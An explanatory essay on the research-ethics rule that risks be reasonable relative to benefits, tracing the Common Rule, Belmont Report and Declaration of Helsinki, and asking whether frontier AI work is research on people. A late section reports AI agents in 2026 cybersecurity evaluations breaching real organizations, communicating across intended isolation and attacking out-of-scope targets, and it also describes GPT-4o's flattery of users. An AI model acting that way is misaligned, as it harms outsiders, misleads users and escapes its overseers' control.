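# The requirement that research risks be reasonable relative to anticipated benefits, and whether it can be applied to frontier AI

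## The requirement and the three texts that state it

A study on human beings may begin only if, among other conditions, its risks are reasonable relative to its anticipated benefits. An independent committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere, decides whether the study meets this requirement. The requirement comes from medicine, where the volunteers who bear an experiment's risks are often not the people who will benefit from it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may put people at risk who never agreed to it, which raises the question of whether the same requirement could apply there.

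In US law, the requirement is one sentence in the Common Rule, the federal policy for the protection of human research subjects. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, an institutional review board (IRB) must determine that the risks to subjects are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result." A subject is a person the study is about or acts on (newer documents tend to use "participant").

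Suppose researchers want to know whether a cheap finger-prick test for iron deficiency agrees with the standard laboratory test. They ask 300 adults who are already having blood drawn to accept one extra prick. The participants gain nothing. They may get a sore finger, and there is a small chance that someone leaks their results. But clinics that can't afford the laboratory test would learn whether they can trust the cheap one, and 300 people are enough to find out. An IRB would very likely find the risks reasonable relative to that anticipated benefit.

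A second team wants to know whether a dietary supplement changes the level of a protein in spinal fluid. It plans two lumbar punctures, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back, on each of eight healthy volunteers. Some of them would have a headache for days, and the procedure occasionally causes more serious harm. Eight people are too few to detect a change of the size the team expects. This study should fail the requirement, because the volunteers would get no benefit and the study would produce hardly any knowledge to justify the risk. The same procedure could pass in a study with enough volunteers and a serious disease at stake.

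The board that makes this judgment has at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through family. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but takes no part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it with written reasons, and approval requires a majority of the members present. The board normally reviews studies that need a full meeting again at least once a year, and it can halt a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. Officials of the institution may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't.

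The Common Rule gives these members no scale for "reasonable", but it does specify what they should weigh. The preceding criterion requires researchers to have minimized the risks, so the board judges only the risk that remains. It counts only the risks and benefits of the research itself, not those of any treatment the subjects would get anyway, and it ignores the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

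The Common Rule also defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely and no more severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A single experienced reviewer can approve a minimal-risk study of a listed kind without a board meeting, but only the full board can reject one.

### From "outweighed" to "reasonable"

The idea that a study's allowable risk should depend on its worth is older than the US rule. In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg included ten standards for permissible experiments in their judgment of Nazi physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. These standards became the Nuremberg Code. Point 5 forbids any experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except perhaps when the physicians are also subjects. Point 6 limits the risk according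 to the humanitarian importance of the problem. A more important problem raises the limit in point 6 but doesn't lift the ban in point 5. Neither point mentions a benefit to the subject.

American regulators also counted the benefit to the subject. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* prints the successive US wordings side by side. In May 1974 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare required a committee at each institution it funded to decide whether the risks were "so outweighed" by the benefit to the subject plus the importance of the knowledge "as to warrant a decision to allow the subject to accept these risks." This was a demanding test, because the benefits had to exceed the risks by enough to justify letting a person take them on. The wording also made clear that the subject, not the committee, accepts the risks.

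In August 1979 the department proposed new regulations that dropped the word "outweighed" and instead required risks to be "reasonable in relation to" the benefits and the knowledge to be gained. The final rule of January 1981 kept that phrase and added "if any" after "anticipated benefits", which made clear that a study could be approved even if it offered its subjects no benefit.

It is hard to tell from the 1981 final rule whether the department, by then renamed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), changed the verb to lower the bar for approval or only to give committees a phrase they could use more easily. HHS (1981) began the rule with a list of eight things the new regulations did, from exempting most survey research to setting out who sits on an IRB, but the reworded test is not on the list. HHS also named the two points on which its proposal had been controversial, and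 both concerned which research the rules would cover. It had wanted IRBs to review all human research at institutions it funded, including research it didn't pay for. It dropped the idea after most of the nearly 100 commenters who addressed it objected and the department's general counsel found no clear mandate for it in the statute.

The phrase has survived a major revision of the policy. In 1991 fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the HHS policy, which became known as the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule then stayed virtually unchanged until 2017, when the agencies issued a major revision that researchers had to follow from January 2019. Most of the changes the report describes concern consent and the reuse of stored data and tissue. The sentence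 about reasonable risks is word for word the same in the revised rule as in the older version, which the Justice Department still keeps in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

The definition of minimal risk changed more. The National Academies show that the 1979 proposal tied it to the daily lives and routine examinations "of healthy individuals". The 1981 rule dropped those words, and later versions have not restored them. People can therefore disagree about whose daily life sets the baseline. Needles and scans are routine for someone in cancer treatment, so if the baseline is the subject's own life, researchers could call many risks "minimal" that a healthy person would not.

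The Common Rule does not appear to have been amended in 2025 or 2026. In October 2024, HHS's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) announced what the department called non-substantive changes to the neighboring subparts, which protect groups such as prisoners and children. The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated in April 2026, lists no revision later than the 2017 one, and the official online text, current to June 2026, shows no change to the approval criteria since then. However, Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) reported in September that HHS had listed a forthcoming rule to revise the Common Rule, including what counts as undue influence on vulnerable subjects, as part of the administration's deregulation drive. Her newsletter is openly hostile to the plan.

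### Beneficence in the Belmont Report

The Belmont Report, which HHS still publishes, is the best-known statement of the principle behind the US test. Congress created a National Commission to identify such principles in July 1974, two months after the first regulation, and the commission's report is dated April 1979. It sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The assessment of risks and benefits falls under beneficence, while informed consent derives mainly from respect for persons and the fair selection of subjects from justice.

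In everyday speech beneficence suggests kindness beyond the call of duty. The commission meant an obligation, and gave it two rules: do not harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. It saw at once that these pull against each other. Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century French physiologist, had held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. But doctors can't avoid harming patients unless somebody finds out what is harmful, and finding out may expose people to harm. The commission did not dissolve this problem. It restated it as a decision about when to pursue benefits despite the risks and when to give them up because of the risks, and it spread the duty widely. Investigators and their institutions owe this forethought to each project. Members of the larger society must recognize the longer-term benefits and risks that come from new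 knowledge and new procedures. (The Common Rule keeps the second of these off the IRB's desk.)

The commission also defined its terms more carefully than most people who talk about "risk-benefit ratios". A risk is the possibility that a harm, or bad outcome, occurs, and people who call a risk "small" may mean that the harm is unlikely, mild, or both. A benefit is something of positive value for health or welfare, and the word does not express a probability. Weighing risk against benefit therefore compares a chance with an outcome. The proper comparisons are harm with benefit, and risk of harm with probability of benefit. A researcher who weighs a 1 in 1,000 chance of kidney damage against "a cure for the disease" has discounted the harm for uncertainty but not the benefit. If the drug has a 1 in 50 chance of working, the researcher should compare the risk of kidney damage with that chance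 of a cure.

Harms may be physical, psychological, legal, social or economic, and they may fall on the subject, the subject's family or society at large. The commission said that risks and benefits to the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight," but it allowed that other people's interests may sometimes justify the risks by themselves, provided the subjects' rights are protected. It did not quantify this weight. It expected quantitative techniques to be available "only on rare occasions" and treated the talk of balances and ratios as metaphor. It still asked committees to be systematic and nonarbitrary, to establish the facts and to check the investigator's estimates against other studies.

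The commission reported a stalemate on at least one hard case, research on children that carries more than minimal risk and offers those children no prospect of direct benefit. Some people hold that such research is inadmissible. Others reply that prohibiting it would rule out much research promising great benefit to children in the future. The commission acknowledged that both sides can appeal to beneficence. In its remarks on assessing research, it named only brutal or inhumane treatment as never justified, whatever the benefits.

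### The Declaration of Helsinki

The third text is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, first adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) shows the old and new wordings side by side, with the drafting group's reasons for the changes.

Under the test in paragraph 16, researchers may conduct medical research on human participants only if "the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens" to those participants. Paragraph 17 requires researchers to carefully compare, beforehand, the predictable risks and burdens to the people and groups involved with the foreseeable benefits to them and to others affected by the condition under study. Researchers must also minimize the risks and burdens, and continuously monitor, assess and document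 them. Under paragraph 18, nobody may take on a study without being confident that someone has properly assessed its risks and burdens and that the researchers can manage them. If the risks and burdens turn out to outweigh the potential benefits, or if there is already conclusive proof of the outcome, researchers must assess whether to continue, modify or immediately stop the study. Continuing therefore remains an option even after researchers find that the risks outweigh the benefits.

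The 2024 revision barely changed these three paragraphs, except to mention burdens alongside risks more consistently. Paragraph 7 was more contentious. It lists the purposes of medical research (knowledge, better treatments, and ultimately individual and public health) and adds that they "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants." The drafters first proposed including "social value" among the purposes, but removed the term after many commenters called it vague. Some commenters asked them to soften or remove the statement about participants' precedence, and others asked them to strengthen it. The drafters kept it, citing the abuses that had led to the Declaration.

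Read strictly, paragraph 7 would forbid the finger-prick study, because participants have an interest in not having a sore finger and the only benefit is knowledge useful to other people. Yet paragraph 16 plainly allows such a study. The drafters answered that people who give free and informed consent sometimes choose trials that mainly or only help others. If so, reconciling the two paragraphs depends largely on consent, and it is unclear what could reconcile them for people who have not been asked for it.

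### How the three tests differ

| | Belmont Report (1979) | Common Rule (1991, revised 2017) | Declaration of Helsinki (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks weighed | Possible harms to subjects, families and society | Risks to subjects from the research itself | Risks and burdens to the people and groups involved |
| Benefits that count | Benefit to the subject, and to society through knowledge | Benefit to subjects, if any, and the importance of the knowledge | Importance of the objective; benefit to participants and to others affected by the condition |
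| Relation required | A "favorable" assessment, with special weight for the subject | Risks reasonable in relation to benefits | Objective outweighs risks and burdens |
| Force | Statement of principles | Binding federal regulation | Professional declaration |

Helsinki is the strictest of the three texts if judged only by its verb, "outweighs," which requires the good to exceed the bad. A board applying "reasonable in relation to" can approve a study without claiming that it does. The commission's position falls somewhere between. It reported that earlier codes and regulations had required benefits to outweigh risks, and itself asked for a "favorable" assessment.

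The texts also differ in what they weigh against the risks. Helsinki's paragraph 16 uses the importance of the objective, which can be great even when the study has little chance of reaching it. The Common Rule uses the knowledge a board can reasonably expect. If the team doing the eight lumbar punctures aimed to prevent dementia, the objective would be important but the expected knowledge would still be close to nothing, so the American wording is stricter here. Helsinki's paragraph 21 closes much of this gap, because since 2024 it has required a design likely to produce reliable, valid and valuable knowledge. The World Medical Association's drafters added that this would not bar well-designed research with low odds of a positive result, such as trials of candidate cancer drugs.

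The texts differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them. The Nuremberg Code was part of a criminal judgment, and it later had influence mostly through the codes that copied it. The commission asked the department to adopt the Belmont Report whole as a statement of policy and made no specific recommendations for administrative action. The Code of Federal Regulations does give the report some legal force, because when a department head decides whether the Common Rule covers an activity, or waives some of the rule's provisions, the decision must be consistent with Belmont's principles.

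The WMA cannot legislate, and it has no power over researchers who disagree with it. Until 2024 it addressed the Declaration primarily to physicians; now it holds that every individual, team and organization in medical research should uphold the principles. In a presentation on the revision, the American Medical Association (2024) acknowledged that some people question the WMA's authority to address anyone but doctors. It responded with a moral argument that doctors have an ethical duty to ensure respect for research participants no matter who performs the research.

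Of the three texts, only the Common Rule is legally binding in its own right, and it covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Institutions may choose their own standard for other research. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's research policy page *DHHS Regulations* applies the federal criteria in full to federally supported work, but allows the university's IRB to adapt them for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency funds or regulates.

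## Deciding whether an activity is research on people, and whether frontier AI development is

An ethics board judges a study's risks only after somebody has decided that the activity is research and involves human subjects. Under the Common Rule, an activity that doesn't meet both conditions needs no board approval, even if it is far more dangerous than studies that boards reject. Applying the requirement to frontier AI therefore starts with these definitions, which fit some of what AI companies do much better than the rest.

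### Who and what the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." The definition includes development, testing and evaluation, so engineers can't avoid it by calling their work testing. The rule doesn't define "generalizable," but boards usually take it to mean knowledge that should hold beyond the people and the institution studied. A hospital is doing research if it randomly assigns wards to two hand-washing routines to learn which one works better in hospitals generally, but not if it counts infections on its own wards to find out which staff need retraining.

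The rule also excludes four kinds of activity that can look like research, and building a commercial product is not one of them. The four are journalism, history and similar work about particular people; public health surveillance; collecting evidence for criminal investigations; and certain intelligence and defense operations.

A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains data, either by interacting or intervening with the person and studying the resulting information, or by using private information that identifies the person, such as a medical record. Intervening includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, so someone can become a subject without ever meeting a researcher.

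The word "about" excludes many people from the definition of a human subject. If a researcher phones factory managers to ask how many machines they own, the managers are not subjects, because their answers are about factories. People whom a study could hurt are also not subjects if the study gathers no information about them. If engineers test a dam by overfilling it, the families in the valley below are not subjects unless the engineers are also studying them.

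Research that fits both definitions still falls outside the rule if it has no federal connection. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply no matter who pays. A few states also have their own laws, such as Maryland, which applies the federal rules to all research on people. In most other states, a company that funds its own behavioral research has no legal duty to submit it to a review board.

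### Research, practice and the note on social experimentation

The Belmont Report draws a different line, between research and medical practice. Practice means interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and aims at conclusions that apply more widely. The report states explicitly that a procedure does not become research just because it is "experimental" in the sense of new, untested or different. A surgeon who tries an entirely new kind of stitch because she thinks this patient will heal better is practicing medicine.

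That seems to help AI companies, since it means that novelty alone doesn't make their work research. But the commission also said that radically new procedures should be studied in formal research early on, so that doctors learn whether they are safe and effective. It made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this. It also held that an activity containing any element of research should undergo review.

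Does that duty extend to a technology released to the whole public? In a footnote to this passage, the commission wrote that the problems of social experimentation may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research. It therefore declined "to make any policy determination" about social experimentation at the time and said one of its successor bodies should address the problem. In the 1970s, people used the term "social experimentation" for things like government trials of a guaranteed income, in which some families received payments and others didn't.

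The footnote makes the Belmont Report a poor authority for either side, because the commission did not say whether social experiments need a board's approval. Selling a chatbot also fits badly into the two categories the commission did define, practice and research. It isn't practice, because the company has aims besides the well-being of each customer, and whether it is research depends on what the company does to learn from it.

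### Facebook and Reddit

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock report changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012. They hid a portion of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a portion of those containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words was about a tenth of a percentage point lower, and the share of negative words was slightly higher.

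This was research on human subjects by any reading of the definitions. It was systematic, it sought a general finding about emotions, and it altered people's surroundings to study their reactions. No board approved it beforehand. The Common Rule didn't bind Facebook, a private company using its own money. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board need not review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The users had accepted Facebook's general terms, but nobody told them about the study. Mary Gray, who works in academia and at an industry research center, recalls in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the public became incensed while scientists celebrated the finding.

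In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any commenter who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some comments responded only to the post, some came from a model trained on arguments that had succeeded on the forum, and some used a language model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, based on their Reddit history. Some accounts falsely claimed personal experience, including as a rape survivor and as a trauma counselor. The researchers' draft reported that the accounts changed minds at roughly three to six times the rate of human commenters. The researchers gave up plans to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the study in April 2025, so that figure was never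 peer reviewed.

In this case, an ethics committee had reviewed the project. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. But the committee could only advise, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum.

Between them, the two cases show how little the definitions achieve without an institution behind them. The Facebook study met the definitions and had no reviewer. The Zurich study had a reviewer who couldn't stop it. (A US board could have.)

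If Facebook had decided to show everyone fewer sad posts permanently, to keep people scrolling, few people would have called that research on human subjects. Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. A legal definition of research that depends on the intention to learn has a similar effect, because it requires review of a careful comparison but not of an untested change.

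### The argument that everyone is in the experiment

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, makes the broadest version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*. She argues that software companies have spent two decades turning society into a laboratory by selling unfinished products in "continual beta" and watching what people do with them. She sees generative AI as an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation," with no formal mechanism for considering the harms. She points to students who use ChatGPT to cheat and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that don't exist. She also argues that people can hardly opt out, because companies are building the technology into the base layers of other applications.

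Her examples vary in how close they come to research. Companies have tested biometric and payment systems on people in refugee camps, and have offered families rent-free housing in return for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment. In those cases, someone is studying an identifiable group and collecting data about it. But a fabricated citation in a legal brief, another of her examples, is a harm caused by a product, whether or not anyone is studying the effects. Taylor seems aware that existing definitions don't cover such cases. She wants regulators and academic disciplines to update the definition of experimentation, and says they can no longer assume that an experiment affects only "a single, visible group of people." In effect, she is asking for the policy on social experimentation that the commission left to its successors.

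Gray's complaint is narrower and easier to fit to the Common Rule. She objects that researchers in companies and universities build statistical models of human behavior from users' data and live interactions with AI systems, and rarely ask for the users' consent. She also thinks the Belmont principles are too individualistic for this work, because a model of how a group behaves can harm members who contributed no data.

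Critics can make the same complaint in purely legal terms by asking why a small academic experiment needs a review board's approval when a chatbot used by millions does not. An American academic needs that approval to run a behavioral experiment on just ten people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 100 million people were using its chatbot, and many of them typed in medical details. The company could learn from their conversations how to build better models and how people behave with them.

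Whether the rule covers an activity depends partly on who funds it. The rule applies to the supported project, not to the recipient, so an AI company is not bound merely because it once accepted federal research money, as some critics claim. The answer also depends on the kind of knowledge involved. The Belmont Report gives theories, principles and statements of relationships as examples of generalizable knowledge, which would include a finding about how people use chatbots but not a list of a model's numerical parameters.

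Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that frontier AI development is by definition unethical experimentation on human subjects. In The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), he argued that subjects can only consent to what they understand, and that nobody can explain or predict these systems. He had said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that even with ordinary software, users click "I agree" and nobody knows what they are agreeing to. In the same interview, he said that makers of cars and drugs must show that their products are safe, whereas critics of AI have to explain how it will go wrong.

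His argument about consent assumes that frontier AI development is research on people, which is the point in dispute. If that is true, the argument shows that the research lacks valid consent. A power station that emits smoke also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and we regulate it without calling the neighbors research subjects.

Yampolskiy's other comparison may fit his argument better. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he likened building more capable AI in September 2026 to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. He advised against doing that type of experiment. Gain-of-function work is clearly research and clearly endangers people who never volunteered. But those people are not its subjects, and regulators deal with the danger mainly through biosafety and biosecurity rules.

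In an interview in The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth," and called this a total dereliction of duty. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he complained about developers "releasing these systems onto hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people." In both cases he is objecting to companies imposing a risk on people. Russian roulette isn't an experiment, and collecting data from it wouldn't make it more acceptable.

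The remedy Russell wants doesn't involve research ethics either. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asked in September 2026 for non-negotiable preconditions on release, like those for aeroplanes and medicines. Makers of both must satisfy a regulator before release. Aircraft passengers are not research subjects, but most of the evidence for a medicine comes from trials on people who consented and whose risks a board reviewed.

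### Objections to the comparison

The most common reply, that AI companies sell products and customers choose to use them, doesn't settle whether the activity is research. Drug companies also run trials in order to sell products, and those trials are still research. Every properly recruited volunteer chooses to take part in a trial, so consent helps determine whether research is ethical, but not whether an activity is research. The reply about choice also doesn't cover people who don't use the product but may be harmed by it, and Russell is most worried about them.

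A stronger objection is that most of the work studies software. A company trains a model by adjusting numbers until the model predicts text or completes tasks better, and it usually tests the model to find out what it can do. The company uses the training text as a source of examples and does not study the people who wrote it. The objection seems right about most training runs, and it is the main reason the definition of a human subject fits frontier AI poorly.

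Philosophers of technology have argued about whether releasing a technology into society is an experiment at all. The idea that it is one comes from the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger. Its supporters argue that because nobody can reliably predict the effects of a new technology, society should monitor them closely and be able to stop the experiment. Ibo van de Poel has derived fifteen conditions for acceptable experiments of this kind from the principles of medical research ethics.

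Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that these are experiments in the sense used by the natural and social sciences. A scientific experimenter controls which system is studied and the conditions it is exposed to, but not the outcome, since otherwise there would be no point in running the experiment. The experimenter also stands outside the system, decides when to intervene and can end the experiment. Kroes admits that this is an ideal and that agricultural field trials, for example, fall short of it, though even there someone outside the system decides what to plant.

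A new technology often works only together with laws, institutions and the people who operate it. Kroes argues that in such cases the idea of an outside experimenter no longer holds. This applies to AI, because a company that releases a model responds to its customers, competitors and regulators, all of whom respond to it, and its own employees use the model at work. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its servers but can't recall one whose parameters it has published, and it can't undo what people have already built or learned with either.

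Kroes argues convincingly that the spread of AI through society is not one big experiment. His argument is weaker against the claim that AI companies do research on people, for two reasons. First, the Common Rule does not require control, so a researcher who only reads old medical records is still doing research on human subjects. Second, companies run many small experiments as AI spreads, and these do meet his standard of control. A company that shows one version of a chatbot to a random half of its users and another version to the rest controls the system, the conditions and the stopping point.

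Kroes's argument also does little to excuse AI companies morally. If a release isn't an experiment because nobody controls it, the people exposed to it are worse off than research subjects, who at least have someone who can stop the study. He explicitly sets the ethical questions aside, and says only that a debate about informed consent should take the difference into account.

Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, summarize Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic and action-guiding experiments. The purpose of an epistemic experiment is to learn how some part of the world works. An action-guiding experiment is done to find out whether a particular action gets a desired result, as when a farmer sows two kinds of wheat to see which yields more. Most experiments on AI products are action-guiding, because the company wants to know which version people prefer and may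 not care why.

Action-guiding experiments, like epistemic ones, can be research. Most clinical trials are action-guiding: doctors test whether a pill lowers blood pressure because they want to lower blood pressure. People originally designed research ethics for these studies. Under the Common Rule, whether an activity is research depends on how widely its findings are meant to apply. Doctors everywhere can use a trial's finding that a pill works, whereas a company's finding that its users prefer shorter replies from its own chatbot may be useful to nobody else.

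Doorn and colleagues also describe a middle position, from Viola Schiaffonati's work on experiments in computing. She distinguishes control that relies on anticipating what will happen from control that people exercise after introducing a device into society. A company that monitors its model after release and corrects it has the second kind, so the release could count as an experiment in a looser sense on her account. A lawyer would still have to ask what the company is trying to learn and about whom.

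### Training, evaluation, release and live testing

These arguments treat "frontier AI development" as one activity, but the definitions apply to what an investigator does in a particular project. The table covers the four main stages separately and does not account for who funds them.

| Stage | Is it a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge? | Does the company obtain data about living individuals? |
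|---|---|---|
| Training | Partly: the main product is a model, but scientists may also learn general lessons about methods | Rarely with public text; arguably when it uses private conversations |
| Pre-release evaluation | Often, since results may bear on other models | Usually not, unless people take part in the test |
| Staged release | Only if the company plans each stage in order to learn from it | Yes, if it studies identifiable users |
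| Live product testing | Sometimes: it depends on whether the result should hold beyond the product | Usually |

Training fits the definition worst. Text that people have published openly isn't private information, and a company that uses it isn't investigating the people who wrote it. Training on private conversations comes closer to meeting the definition, because a user who asks a chatbot about a rash can reasonably expect that the exchange won't become public. If the company can identify the user and analyzes the conversation, it may meet the second half of the definition. Whether it meets the first half is doubtful as long as the purpose is a better product.

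Pre-release evaluation is often research in the ordinary sense. An evaluator designs tasks, runs a model on them many times and reports what it can do. But the evaluator is studying a model, which is not a living individual. If an evaluator recruits novices and gives half of them a chatbot to see whether they do better at a laboratory procedure, the novices are human subjects, and a review board would easily recognize the study as research on people.

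In a staged release, a company gives the model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This resembles the phases of a drug trial, but a drug company decides before each phase what it will measure and what result would stop the trial. An AI company that only waits for complaints is being cautious but isn't investigating anything. The more rigorously it plans to learn from each stage, the closer the release comes to being research on the early users. As in the Facebook case, this creates an odd incentive to be less rigorous.

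Live testing on users fits the definitions best. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Before the full release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The trial was systematic, changed what people encountered, and recorded how they reacted. It probably still wasn't research under the Common Rule, because OpenAI only wanted to decide whether to release one update. If the company had set out to learn whether flattery by chatbots makes people dependent on them, the same trial would have qualified, setting aside the funding requirement.

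OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab to support a study of almost that kind. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 participants used ChatGPT in different ways while researchers measured loneliness and emotional dependence. The participants consented, and a board reviewed the study. So an AI company can work within the normal system when it openly studies people. The remaining cases are those where it learns about people while building a product.

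### Evaluations that reached people outside

In 2026, several evaluations affected outsiders who were neither users nor participants. In the best documented case, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

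METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (METR 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. In Kroes's terms, OpenAI had lost control of both the system under study and its surroundings, and it didn't find out until a week after the attack ended.

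On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The breaches dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful code from one of the models had run on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

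These incidents support Yampolskiy's argument on The Great Simplification that a system is now already dangerous during testing, before its developer decides whether to deploy it, but they don't support his claim about human subjects. The evaluations were systematic investigations, and other researchers could learn from the results. But OpenAI was studying its agents, not the staff of Hugging Face, and Anthropic wasn't studying the organizations its models broke into. Under the Common Rule, the people who had to deal with the damage weren't human subjects, just as the families below the dam weren't.

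A board that looked only for human subjects would therefore have found none and had nothing to review. It would have reached the same answer for an evaluation that put no real outsider at risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran such an evaluation on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off and only simulated targets. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

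## Listing the risks, reducing them and deciding which benefits count

Once an activity counts as research on people, the board has several questions to settle before it weighs the risks against the benefits. Suppose a clinic treats opioid addiction with a daily medicine, and researchers want to know whether text-message reminders help patients keep taking it. They plan to enroll 400 patients, send reminders to a randomly chosen half, and count how many in each group are still in treatment after six months.

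### From a sound design to the added risk

The board first asks whether the study can answer its question, because a study that can't has no benefit to set against even a small risk. The National Commission's 1978 report on review boards lists what a board should find before approving a study, and the first item is that the methods suit the study's objectives. The Common Rule has no separate criterion for this, but it requires procedures "consistent with sound research design" and lets a board count only the knowledge it can reasonably expect from the study.

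How far boards should go into a study's design is less clear. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* says that boards often ask investigators to change the design, and describes this as outside the boards' usual mission. But a board can hardly apply the rule without looking at the design, as the spinal-fluid study with too few volunteers shows.

Next, the board lists the possible harms. A text message is unlikely to injure anyone physically, but it might upset a patient who is trying not to think about drugs. A relative might read it, or an employer might find out and fire the patient. A court might demand the study's records of illegal drug use. The board needs separate estimates of each harm's probability and severity. A relative seeing a message is fairly likely and usually mild, while a court order is unlikely and could be very serious. The Belmont Report asks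 investigators to explain how they arrived at their estimates, especially when they can describe a risk only in words like "slight".

Then the researchers remove unnecessary risks. They can word the messages so that a relative wouldn't understand them, and store the results without names. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires them to use procedures patients are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment, whenever appropriate. Here, that means taking results from the clinic's routine urine tests instead of ordering new ones. The Belmont Report adds a more basic check, which is whether the study needs human subjects at all.

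Researchers don't have to reduce risk to the lowest possible level. The commission asked for the safest procedures consistent with sound design. The current rule, which East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Human Research* (2021) reproduces, requires procedures that do not "unnecessarily" expose subjects to risk. Under either wording, if researchers can't interpret their results without asking subjects about illegal drug use, they can keep that item in the study, and the board has to weigh the legal risk. How low the risk can go therefore depends largely on the choice of research question.

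Finally, the board counts only the risks and benefits that the study adds. Patients at this clinic may relapse, overdose or suffer side effects from the medicine whether or not anyone texts them, so those risks don't count. The benefits of the medicine don't count either, because patients would get them anyway.

The added risk is harder to identify when a study decides which of two ordinary treatments a patient gets. In the SUPPORT trial, doctors randomly assigned 1,316 extremely premature babies to the lower or upper part of the range of oxygen levels that hospitals already used. *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (SUPPORT Study Group, 2010) reported that 19.9% of the babies in the lower group died before discharge, compared with 16.2% in the upper group. Among survivors, severe eye disease was about half as common in the lower group. Defenders of the trial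 said that both groups had received accepted care, so taking part added no risk. In 2013, HHS's research protection office criticized the consent forms for not telling parents about these risks. The office seems right that they were risks of the research, because the trial changed the oxygen level many of the babies received. The defenders may still be right that the babies were no worse off on average than they would have been outside the trial.

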